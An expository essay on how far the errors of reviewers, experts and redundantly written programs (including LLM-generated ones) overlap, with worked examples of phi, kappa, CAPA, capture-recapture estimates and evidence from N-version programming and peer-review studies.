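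Avizienis and Lyu cited their own experiment with six programs, in which 82 faults were found before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this counts faults when it should count failures, since two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published a test of independence. After acceptance, further testing of the six programs found five more faults, including another identical pair. A code inspection then found six more, all different. The sample is tiny, but the result of the further testing fits Knight and Leveson's suspicion that ordinary checks remove individual slips and leave shared mistakes behind.

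The strongest reply was a replication by a NASA-led team, which collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. Kelly, one of the critics, was on that team.

Joseph argued that two programs which fail together but give different wrong answers should not count as a system failure, because the system will not accept either answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has failed, and this is surely right for an anti-missile system. But Joseph's objection matters more for reviewers than for multi-version systems, because when a reviewer recalculates a producer's figure, two different wrong answers reveal that something is wrong. Counts of coincident failures can therefore overestimate what such a reviewer would miss. This doesn't happen with yes-or-no questions, because two people who both get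 one wrong must have given the same answer.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this problem, and their data show that a second program still helped. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed all 162 pairs made up of one program from each university. On average, the two programs in a pair failed together on about one test in 92,000, while a single program failed on one in 1,400. Joint failures were 64 times rarer than single failures, but 30 times more common than independence predicts. Popov and colleagues warn that there is no reason to expect either ratio in another project.

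The average also hides how much the pairs differed. Only 36 of the 162 failed together more often than chance predicts. In 54 pairs both programs failed at times but never on the same test, and in the other 72 at least one program never failed. The bad average came from a minority of pairs with a great deal of overlap. Someone who relies on one particular pair can't learn much from the average and needs to measure that pair's overlap.

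### Forcing a difference

If separation isn't enough, the natural next step is to require different methods, but people rarely know in advance which errors each method will miss. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues warn that nobody can simply assume a negative covariance, and that a very different method may be the wrong choice if it is much worse overall.

Keeping teams apart can also let through errors in the requirements. According to the same review, Boeing decided against separately written software versions on its 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against such errors, which every version would otherwise inherit. Airbus did use separately written versions on the A320, A330 and A340.

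Popov and colleagues argue that forced diversity can help even if the methods don't have different weaknesses. Suppose one method produces a flawed program 5% of the time and another 50% of the time, but nobody knows which is which. Suppose also that any two flawed programs fail on the same inputs, which is the worst case. If two teams each choose a method by tossing a coin, both programs will be flawed 7.6% of the time. If each team has to use a different method, both will be flawed only 2.5% of the time. Letting the teams choose is better only if each picks the better method more than about 76% of the time. Forced diversity therefore protects against a bad choice of method. Someone who already knows which method is better needs this protection less, and may do better to use that method twice.

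They also examined programs that people wrote in C and Pascal to solve a mathematical problem. Pairs with one program in each language failed together on some input in 1.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% for pairs chosen without regard to language. The lower rate seems to have come from the quality of the Pascal programs rather than from the difference in language, since 90% of the Pascal programs were free of failures, compared with 79% of the C programs. When both programs in a pair were faulty, the mixed pairs failed together 76% of the time and the others 60%. There were only three faulty Pascal programs, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that changing the language made people's mistakes more different.

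### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it easy to write a program many times, and researchers have started to use them to repeat the old experiments. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They used 23 models in five agent systems and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran these on a million random tests.

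Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, but at least two failed together on 429 tests, 3.7 times the 115 that independence predicts. This excess is smaller than the tenfold excess of 1986 because one very bad program failed 10,469 tests, which accounts for most of the 115 coincidences expected by chance. Without that program, chance predicts only about 30, and at least two of the others still failed together on at least 419 tests.

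Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so these programs sometimes reported that the points didn't fit when they did. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least one test. In 81 of those pairs, they failed exactly the same tests.

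Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That may be true of a smaller group of failures, which involved an ambiguity about how to measure angles. The circle mistake looks more like the ones students made in 1986, when the question was clear and many people took the same wrong shortcut. We can't tell from the experiment whether the models made this mistake because the problem is hard or because they learned from much the same text.

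Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested which forced differences help. Twelve models, mostly small or fairly old, wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and under three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers then took three programs at a time, let the majority decide each answer, and compared the improvement in reliability with what they would have seen if the programs had failed independently.

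| What the three programs had in common | Share of the possible improvement achieved | Share when it varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Kind of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. Asking a model to be unconventional evidently does not give it a different difficulty function. Even the mixed groups achieved less than half of the possible improvement. Part of this shortfall must come from tests that are hard for programs from any model, because the benchmark for independence treats all the tests of a problem as equally hard. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

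Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, most of the 34 faulty programs contained the same mistake, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, but these programs used overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions. Two programs can therefore fail on different tests because of the same misunderstanding, and a different set of tests might make them fail together.

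## Measuring how far errors overlap

Someone who relies on a particular pair of reviewers or programs can measure how far their errors overlap by giving both the same items with known answers and counting how often both get an item wrong.

To compare two reviewers, an evaluator can give both the same mix of correct work and work with known errors. Each reviewer checks all of it alone, without knowing where the errors are. An error counts as found only if the reviewer identifies that particular error, since an objection to something else on the same page would not have removed it. The evaluator then multiplies the two miss rates and compares the result with the share of errors that both reviewers missed.

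Suppose reviewers A and B check work with 100 known errors:

| | B misses | B finds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A misses | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A finds | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A and B each missed 30 of 100 errors. If their misses were independent, we would expect them to have nine in common (30% of 30%). They had 20 in common, which means B missed two-thirds of the errors A missed, compared with 30% of errors overall.

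The next step is to repeat the comparison among errors of similar difficulty. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each reviewer misses five of 50 easy errors and 25 of 50 hard ones. Difficulty alone would then produce 13 joint misses, four more than independence predicts. If there are 11 more than independence predicts, something else explains the other seven. Almost any reviewer who works the same way would share the four misses due to difficulty, but one with a different background might not share the other seven.

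The difficulty levels should be based on other people's miss rates, because levels based on A's and B's own results would already reflect their overlap. Even then, if everyone learned from the same textbook, the errors it causes will look hard to catch, and overlap that a different reviewer could have avoided will be mistaken for difficulty.

The same procedure can compare a reviewer with a producer if both answer the same questions. If the reviewer will inspect finished work instead of redoing it, a more direct test is to compare how often the reviewer misses this producer's errors with how often the reviewer misses other people's.

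### Putting a number on the overlap

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros, with a one for each miss. If A misses a share *a* of the errors and B a share *b*:

phi = (share both miss − *a* × *b*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

In the example, this is (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.52. A value of 0 means no association, and 1 means the two reviewers miss exactly the same errors.

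Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), starts from how often two judges are both right or both wrong. It applies a standard measure of agreement called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A and B find 60 of the same errors and miss 20 of the same errors, so they agree on 80% of the 100 errors. Independent reviewers with the same miss rates would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), which is again 0.52.

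The two measures always coincide when the judges are equally accurate. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa then equals the share of answers one judge would have to copy from the other to produce the same overlap. The half-copier described earlier has a kappa of 0.5. A and B overlap about as much as if B had copied slightly more than half of A's answers, though B may not have copied any.

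Kappa is harder to interpret when two judges differ in accuracy. Suppose judge A misses 30 of 100 errors and judge B misses only ten, all among A's 30. The overlap couldn't be larger, yet kappa is 0.41 and phi is 0.51. A low kappa between a strong judge and a weak one may therefore reflect the gap in ability rather than a difference in which errors they miss.

Neither measure distinguishes between two wrong answers that match and two that don't. This matters when a reviewer redoes the work, since a mismatch reveals a problem. The rate used in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, does make the distinction. Suppose that our 100 items are questions with four options, and that on 12 of the 20 that A and B both get wrong they choose the same option. The rate is 60%, compared with the one-third we would expect if they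 picked wrong options at random. The baseline depends on the number of options, and was only 12.7% for a set of questions that mostly had ten. (For ratings, the same researchers correlated the differences between each model's score and a human's.)

This rate doesn't measure how often both judges err. A pair that erred together only once in 1,000 questions would score 100% if both gave the same wrong answer. Any pair that erred together on yes-or-no questions would also score 100%, because each question has only one wrong answer.

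### CAPA

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas in a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). CAPA uses the same formula as kappa but counts two judges as agreeing only if they give the same answer.

In the example, A and B give the same answer on 72 questions, 60 that both got right and 12 where they made the same mistake. The expected agreement is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both choose the same wrong option, which is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3, or 52%. CAPA is then 0.20 / 0.48, about 0.42. It would be 0.58 if all 20 shared errors matched and 0.17 if none did. For yes-or-no questions, this version of CAPA is the same as kappa. For free-form answers, Goel and colleagues drop the last term because two wrong answers would almost never match by chance.

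The full version also uses the probability each language model assigns to each option. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the products. The average of these sums is the observed agreement. The average probability that each model gives to the right option replaces its accuracy.

Goel and colleagues give an example in which two models choose the same option as each other on each of two questions, getting one right and one wrong, but one model is noticeably more confident than the other. Error consistency is 1, while CAPA is 0.21, which Goel and colleagues regard as more accurate.

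CAPA's use of probabilities may be right for comparing how models work, but it can badly mislead someone arranging a check. Suppose two copies of one model give 60% probability to the right answer on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 60% to the wrong answer on the rest. If each copy reports its likelier answer, they make exactly the same errors, so neither can catch the other's. Yet CAPA for this pair is 0.04, because it treats each answer as an independent random draw. When a reviewer will act on a single answer, the version of CAPA without probabilities is the better choice.

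| Measure | Value in the example | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi | 0.52 | Whether the wrong answers match |
| Error consistency (kappa) | 0.52 | Whether the wrong answers match; also hard to read when accuracies differ |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60%, against 33% by chance | How often both err |
| CAPA, without probabilities | 0.42 | That some wrong answers are more tempting than others |

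None of the four measures accounts for how much harm an error does or separates difficulty from other causes of overlap. They also depend on what goes into the sample. If we add 900 correct items to the 100 errors and neither reviewer raises a false alarm, phi rises from 0.52 to 0.66, even though the reviewers missed the same errors. It is better to calculate overlap separately for misses and false alarms. A plain count may be the most useful figure for deciding whether B is worth having after A. Here, B misses 20 of the 30 errors that A leaves.

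### Estimating errors that nobody found

All of this requires a list of the errors, which nobody has for new work. Software inspectors have tried to get round the problem with capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches and marks some animals, releases them, and later catches a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population. With two reviewers, the errors that A finds are the marked animals:

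estimated errors in all = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

A and B each found 70 errors, 60 of them in common, so the formula gives an estimated total of 70 × 70 / 60, or about 82. Together they found 80 different errors, which would leave about two undiscovered, but 20 actually remain.

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) shows how the number of errors that both reviewers missed is estimated from the other three cells of the table. If the reviewers are independent, the odds ratio, (both find × both miss) / (only A finds × only B finds), equals 1, so the missing cell must be 10 × 10 / 60, or about 1.7. But the real odds ratio for A and B is 12, so the estimate is one-twelfth of the true number. The method assumes independence, which is what needs measuring. When two reviewers find mostly the same errors, the formula gives a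 low estimate of how many remain, though the overlap may only mean that they are good at finding the same things.

Differences in how hard defects are to find are enough to make the capture-recapture formula underestimate how many remain. In one setting that El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated, a program contains 20 easy defects and ten hard ones, and two inspectors each find 72% of the easy ones and 8% of the hard ones. On average, they find 20 of the 30 defects between them, including about ten that both find. The formula then gives an estimate of about 22 defects in total, which implies that about two remain when there are actually ten.

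Applying the formula separately to easy and hard errors removes this part of the bias but not the rest. If A and B miss the same two easy errors and the same 18 hard ones, separate estimates raise the predicted number of errors missed by both only from two to three.

Tests with real inspectors gave similar results. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from software professionals at NASA who read requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none of the models was accurate enough. The paper recommends a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimation in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*.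 They tried grouping the errors by how many people had found them, but according to Briand and colleagues, one grouping still produced estimates that were too low and another produced estimates that were too high.

A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that if inspectors have found 20 of 30 defects and the organisation requires 57%, an estimate of 24 defects wrongly implies that they found 83%, but the true figure, 67%, also meets the requirement. In their simulations, a version of the formula that corrects for small samples led to better decisions than never inspecting again. But that version doesn't adjust for reviewers' tendency to miss the same errors, and its estimate for A and B is still 82. An organisation that required reviewers to find 90% of errors would pass this work on an estimate of 98%, when the true figure is 80%.

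The bias can also run the other way if the reviewers have different strengths. In the second railway signalling program described earlier, two code readers would together miss 25% of the faults on average, but the formula applied to their average results predicts 9%. A reader and a tester would miss 18%, but the formula predicts 33%, which makes the better pair look much worse. The capture-recapture figure for two reviewers who work the same way should therefore be treated as a minimum.

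The output does not show when the assumption fails. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used the method to count actions missing from the logs of AI agents. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. The intervals were typically less than four actions wide, but the estimates were on average about 54 actions too low. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the system, increased the number of runs in which the interval contained the true count to 269.

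### Planted errors

A researcher who plants errors has a known list to work from. In 1972 Mills proposed using planted faults to estimate how many natural ones remain in a program. Suppose a tester finds 45 of 50 planted faults, which is 90%, and also finds 36 natural ones. If those 36 are 90% of the natural faults, there were 40, and four remain.

Planting faults to estimate how many natural ones remain works only if both kinds are equally easy to find. If a tester has found 36 natural faults and that is really 60% of them, there were 60 and 24 remain. Briand and colleagues cite an argument by Musa and others that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones.

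Unrealistic planted errors will usually make overlap look too small as well. Both reviewers will find the obvious ones, and the person planting them can include only errors they can imagine. If that person learned the same wrong rule as the reviewers, the test won't contain the errors that rule causes.

The problem shows up when reviewers catch far more planted errors than natural ones that come to light later, through failures or complaints. The best remedy is to plant real errors from past work, especially ones that got through an earlier check. For the NASA data, researchers did something close to this by putting back defects that people had made while writing the documents or had discovered in later stages of development. Inspectors sometimes found the same defect in different places and described it differently, so the researchers had two people merge the lists to avoid counting shared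 finds as separate ones.

Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argue that methods for estimating the number of defects also need testing on defects that arise naturally in real development, and they used requirements documents from a student project to do so. Even real errors can be included in a test only after someone has found them, so the measured overlap will tend to leave out the blind spots that everyone shares.

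### Too few errors

A joint miss rate is hard to estimate because joint misses are rare. If 2% of items contain an error, 1,000 items contain about 20. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors independently would both miss about two of them. Even if the reviewers have no misses in common in this sample, the true joint miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

A confidence interval shows this. Klein and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which draws items at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original, and then recalculates kappa. This is repeated many times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For A and B, with 100 errors, it runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They also applied the method to a well-known ranking of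 52 vision models by how closely the models' errors matched people's, and every model's interval overlapped its neighbour's.

Kappa is also unreliable when judges are very accurate. If neither judge makes a mistake, kappa is undefined, and if only one makes mistakes, kappa is zero however many that judge makes. The second case is common in small samples from accurate judges, and it pulls the estimates down. A low kappa between two excellent judges on a short test is therefore very weak evidence that their errors are independent.

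Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 items per judge, hard enough that accuracy is around 75% and no more than 90%. When measuring misses, each item must contain an error, so this means 1,000 errors, which few organisations will have. Harder items give more information per item, but they also change the mix. Anyone who uses them should record results by difficulty and weight them to match ordinary work, as in the earlier calculation with label faults. If there are too few errors even for that, reporting the counts is more honest than reporting a correlation to two decimal places.

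### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose two reviewers each give the right verdict on 95% of 1,000 yes-or-no items and their errors are unrelated. Both will be wrong on two or three items. Now suppose the answer key is wrong on 30 items. The reviewers will usually both be right on these but marked wrong. They will seem to err together on about 30 items, when only six would be expected from their apparent error rates, and phi will be 0.33 instead of zero.

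A faulty answer key inflates the measured overlap more when the reviewers are more accurate. If the reviewers are right 99% of the time, the same faulty key produces a phi of 0.74, because about three-quarters of their apparent errors are now mistakes in the key. The reviewers will also seem to give the same wrong answer on those items, since both give the true one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and Goel and colleagues both find that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and faulty keys could account for part of that finding.

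Judges that agree with each other more than with the answer key may be making the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found this pattern on all seven sets of graded items in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared language models that grade work against a list of criteria with two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted grade. They note that noisy labels in the key or a shared tendency to grade harshly could produce the pattern.

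One study allowed for shared harshness by measuring how often each language model gave the same wrong grade to other items with the same criterion and human label. These rates predicted that the language models would repeat one decision model's grade on its most confident errors 50.3% of the time. They did so 96.0% of the time, so shared harshness can't fully explain the overlap. But among items rated by several people, 62 of the 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about, and many of those items may not have had one right answer.

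Even the rule for combining human ratings can change a model's measured error. In a set of essays by language learners, nearly half of the average human ratings fell exactly halfway between two grades. One decision model seemed to grade almost half a level too low when Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these averages up, but the difference nearly disappeared when they rounded down.

It helps to report results separately for items on which all raters agreed, and to try another rounding rule. Someone should also recheck every item on which both judges reject the answer key, ideally without knowing which answer the key gives. Rechecking only those items can only reduce the measured overlap, so they should also recheck a random sample of the others in the same way.

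A wrong answer key can also hide shared errors. If the person who wrote it learned from the same textbook as both judges, the mistakes all three share will be marked correct, and a colleague with the same training won't catch them by rechecking the key. Finding those mistakes requires a source outside the group, such as a physical measurement or a record of what later failed.

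## Choosing a reviewer by training, experience and evidence

Measuring overlap takes two reviewers and a long list of known errors. Most people who arrange a check must choose a reviewer before they have either, so they judge candidates by their training, their years of experience and the information they would use. A model from psychology helps show how much each of these is likely to matter.

### Cues and weights

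Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, ask why experts who work separately give such similar answers. In their model, all the experts look at the same cues, or pieces of information about the case. Each expert gives the cues weights that add up to 1 and combines the weighted cues into an opinion. The opinion also contains some random error, for example when the expert misreads a cue.

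Suppose two engineers estimate how many more years a bridge will last from its age, its traffic, the amount of corrosion, the length of its cracks and how far it sags under a load. The correlation between their estimates depends on five quantities:

- *c*, the average correlation between cues. It is high here if older bridges also tend to have more corrosion and longer cracks.
- *N*, the number of cues.
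- *v*, the variance of an expert's weights, which is zero for someone who weighs every cue equally.
- *s*, the correlation between the two experts' weights.
- *d*, the noise ratio, which is the variance of an expert's random error divided by the variance the opinions would have without it.

If both experts weigh the cues equally unevenly and are equally noisy, the formula is:

correlation = [*c* + (1 − *c*)((*N* − 1)*sv* + 1/*N*)] / {[*c* + (1 − *c*)((*N* − 1)*v* + 1/*N*)] × (1 + *d*)}

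The top measures how far the two sets of estimates move together, and the bottom measures how much each set varies.

For example, an engineer who puts 60% of the weight on corrosion and 10% on each of four other cues has a weight variance of 0.05. Suppose the noise ratio is 0.25. If the other engineer uses identical weights, *s* is 1 and the two expressions in square brackets are equal. The correlation is then 1/1.25, or 0.80, and the engineers' judgments differ only because of noise.

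Now suppose the other engineer puts 59% of the weight on cracks, 20% on corrosion and 7% on each of the rest. These weights are unrelated to the first engineer's, so *s* is 0. If the cues correlate at 0.3, the top of the formula is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 and the bottom is (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) × 1.25 = 0.725. The correlation is therefore 0.44 / 0.725, or about 0.61.

The same formula also applies to two engineers who use different evidence. In the last row of this table, each engineer gives equal weight to two cues that the other ignores.

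| How the engineers use the cues | Cues unrelated | Cues correlate at 0.3 | Cues correlate at 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same weights | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated weights | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Two cues each, none in common | 0 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

If training mainly affects which cues a person thinks important, hiring someone with a different background is roughly a move from the top row to the middle one. When the cues correlate at 0.6, this lowers the correlation only from 0.80 to 0.72. Even if one engineer focuses on corrosion and the other on cracks, both are looking at signs of the same decay. Giving the second engineer separate evidence lowers the correlation further, especially when that evidence has little to do with what the first engineer saw.

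Broomell and Budescu similarly found that, over most of the range they consider realistic, the correlation between cues affects experts' agreement more than the weights the experts give those cues. They also simulated thousands of experts who weighed eight cues differently, and even large differences in weighting had little effect on how closely the experts agreed.

The top row shows that new evidence does nothing if both engineers receive it and treat it alike. Broomell and Budescu also calculate that giving everyone another cue usually improves a group's accuracy less than adding another judge, unless the new cue greatly reduces the average correlation between cues. A second corrosion reading for everybody would therefore add little, but a load test that only the reviewer sees might be worthwhile.

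### Agreement about the truth

The table shows correlations between opinions, but the usefulness of a second check depends on how the errors are correlated. Broomell and Budescu also give a formula for how closely the opinions agree when the truth is held fixed.

Suppose each cue correlates at 0.5 with the number of years the bridge will actually last, and at 0.3 with the other cues. Holding the bridge's actual lifespan fixed lowers the correlation between engineers with the same weights from 0.80 to 0.69. For engineers with unrelated weights it falls from 0.61 to 0.40, and for those with separate evidence it falls from 0.37 to 0.09, which makes their opinions almost conditionally independent. Each engineer in this last pair is less accurate, because two cues contain less information than five, and their estimates correlate with the actual lifespan at 0.55 instead of 0.59. That loss of accuracy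 seems small compared with the gain in independence.

Noise also lowers the correlation, but without any such benefit. If the noise ratio rises from 0.25 to 1, the correlation between two engineers with the same weights falls from 0.80 to 0.50. They still share every mistake that comes from their weights, and each engineer's correlation with the truth drops from 0.59 to 0.46. Averaging two opinions partly cancels random errors, but choosing a steadier engineer would have been better. Broomell and Budescu warn against choosing unreliable experts because they appear uncorrelated.

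The model assumes that experts are unbiased and combine cues by simple addition, so it leaves out errors learned in training, such as a wrong formula in a textbook. If the producer's errors come mostly from such a formula, a reviewer who learned a different one may be more useful than the table suggests.

### How closely human experts agree

Experts' opinions are often very similar. Broomell and Budescu collect correlations between experts of 0.84 to 0.97 from studies of sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 from economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 from medicine. The correlation was only 0.60 among thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who forecast its annual advertising pages, even though they all had the same five pieces of information.

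Some of this agreement may reflect accuracy, but Broomell and Budescu found that accuracy alone usually couldn't explain agreement as high as their model predicts. In their examples, the minimum correlation that accuracy required was never above 0.5, and was often much lower.

They also tested the model on sixteen people who play fantasy baseball, a game that rewards predicting how real players will perform. Each participant estimated the value of 40 players from a few statistics, without seeing the players' names, so nobody could draw on private knowledge. The researchers varied which statistics each group saw, and had participants judge some players again a few days later to measure noise.

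| Statistics shown | Average correlation between the statistics | Predicted correlation between people | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four on batters | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Another four on batters | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Five on batters | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Five on pitchers | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The predictions are close and in the right order. Of the two groups that saw four statistics, the one whose statistics were more closely related agreed more, as expected. But people who saw all five batting statistics agreed less than people who saw only four of them, even when those four were less closely related. The correlation between cues is therefore not enough to predict agreement, and how people weigh the cues also matters.

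This test had only three to five people in each group. It was also easier than choosing a reviewer, because the researchers estimated each person's weights and noise from the judgments themselves, which don't exist for a candidate who has not yet done any work.

### Chiropractors and radiologists

If training gives people different weaknesses, two readers from different professions should together miss fewer abnormalities than two equally good readers from the same profession. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) used data relevant to this question. Five chiropractors, three chiropractic radiologists and five medical radiologists separately examined 300 X-rays of the lower spine, 50 of which showed a serious problem such as a fracture or a tumour. In a second dataset, fourteen readers from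 the same professions examined MRI scans.

The researchers drew groups of readers at random and let the majority decide each case. They scored the results by adding the share of abnormal images caught to the share of normal images cleared, then subtracting one. Every group they drew scored higher than its members did on average. Groups of three or five reading X-rays reliably raised fewer false alarms, but their improvement in catching abnormal images was too small to distinguish from chance. Groups of three reading MRI scans improved on both measures.

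The study does not show whether mixing professions helps, because it did not compare mixed groups with groups from one profession. Its thirteen X-ray readers form 55 mixed pairs and 23 pairs from a single profession. Anyone who knows each reader's profession and ratings could count the abnormal X-rays that both members of each pair missed, then compare mixed and single-profession pairs of similar ability. Until someone does this, the study supports using several readers but not choosing them from different professions.

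In that study, the majority verdict of three readers was more accurate than the best reader's only when their scores differed by less than about 0.17 on average. With larger differences, the best reader alone was more accurate. An organisation that accepts a much weaker reviewer to get one from another profession could therefore make worse decisions. The damage depends on how it combines the verdicts. Two weak reviewers can outvote a good one, whereas a weak reviewer who can only raise objections will mostly add false alarms.

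The study's design also made any effect of a difference in training hard to detect. The readers in each group had all seen the same images, and those who read the X-rays had met beforehand to agree on how to use the rating form. Two experts had confirmed that each abnormality was visible on its X-ray, so the study excluded abnormalities that X-rays can't show. Readers from every profession would miss those, and only other evidence, such as an MRI scan or a blood test, would reveal them.

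### Planted errors in scientific papers

Peer review is the best-studied case of experts checking other experts. A journal sends a manuscript to a few reviewers in the same field as its authors, and they usually see little else. They therefore have much the same background and evidence.

Several experiments have measured what such reviewers miss. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and her colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a detectable difference to this number.

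Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger trial in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers each received three papers. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors overall, finding on average 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

The reviewers caught some errors more often than others. In every paper, they most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues single out errors concerning a study's context as ones that editors should not expect reviewers to catch. This makes sense if a reviewer has to look beyond the manuscript to notice them. A second reviewer with the same habits would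 mostly help catch flaws like biased randomisation, which the first had a fair chance of finding anyway.

Some reviewers may have scored low because they stopped listing errors once they had found enough to reject the paper. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Trisha Greenhalgh recalled reviewing a paper for the *BMJ* without knowing that the journal's editors had planted eight errors in it. She wrote that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if asked. An experimenter who counted only the flaws in her report would have recorded several misses, although her verdict was right. But stopping early can't explain most of the low scores, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did.

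Reviewers also differed a great deal. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical article on scholarly publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors found in the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally good and thorough, and had found each error independently of the other errors, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore much better than others, or wrote much fuller reports. An editor who can identify these reviewers may gain more by using them than by looking for a reviewer with an unusual background.

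### What training changed

The *BMJ* trial tested whether training helps. One group of reviewers attended a workshop, another received a package to study alone, and a third had no training. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) found that one trained group noticed an average of 3.14 major errors and the other 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Even the trained group that found more missed 65% of the errors, and the benefit had disappeared six months later. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, examined ten studies of training for reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

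Better detection is useful, but these studies don't show that training makes reviewers' errors more different. Sending everyone on the same course could make their errors more alike by teaching them to look for the same faults. Suppose two reviewers each have a 30% chance of finding any given error. If they work independently, together they miss 49% of errors on average. A course then teaches both to find every error on a list that covers 30% of the total, and they stop looking for anything else. Each still finds 30%, but together they now miss 70%. Giving them different lists would avoid this, and if the lists didn't overlap, the pair would miss only 40%.

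Training also may not change preferences that a whole field shares. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a paper. Both versions described the same methods, but one reported that a treatment made a difference and the other that it did not. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference, gave its methods lower marks and were less likely to recommend it.

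Researchers usually also hope for a positive result. When they get one, they may look less hard for mistakes, and their reviewers are less careful then too. A reviewer from another university has no tie to the researchers but can easily have the same preference. Having someone assess the methods before seeing the results is more promising, because it removes the information that causes the bias.

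### Errors that were there all along

*Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) avoided the problems with planted errors by using a published paper on stem-cell treatment for heart failure that already contained many contradictions. For example, one percentage was impossible for a group of 200 patients. A measurement also fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7.

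Researchers asked 260 people, half of them medical students, to search a paper's tables and figures for discrepancies. The researchers and readers together found 39, but the average reader missed 95.3% of them and 62% of readers found none. Most readers (82%) missed even the most noticeable discrepancy. No reader noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

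Adding another reader of the same kind would help little here. Even if all the discrepancies were equally hard to find, two average readers working separately would find only about 9% of them. Because some were much harder than others, the real figure would be lower.

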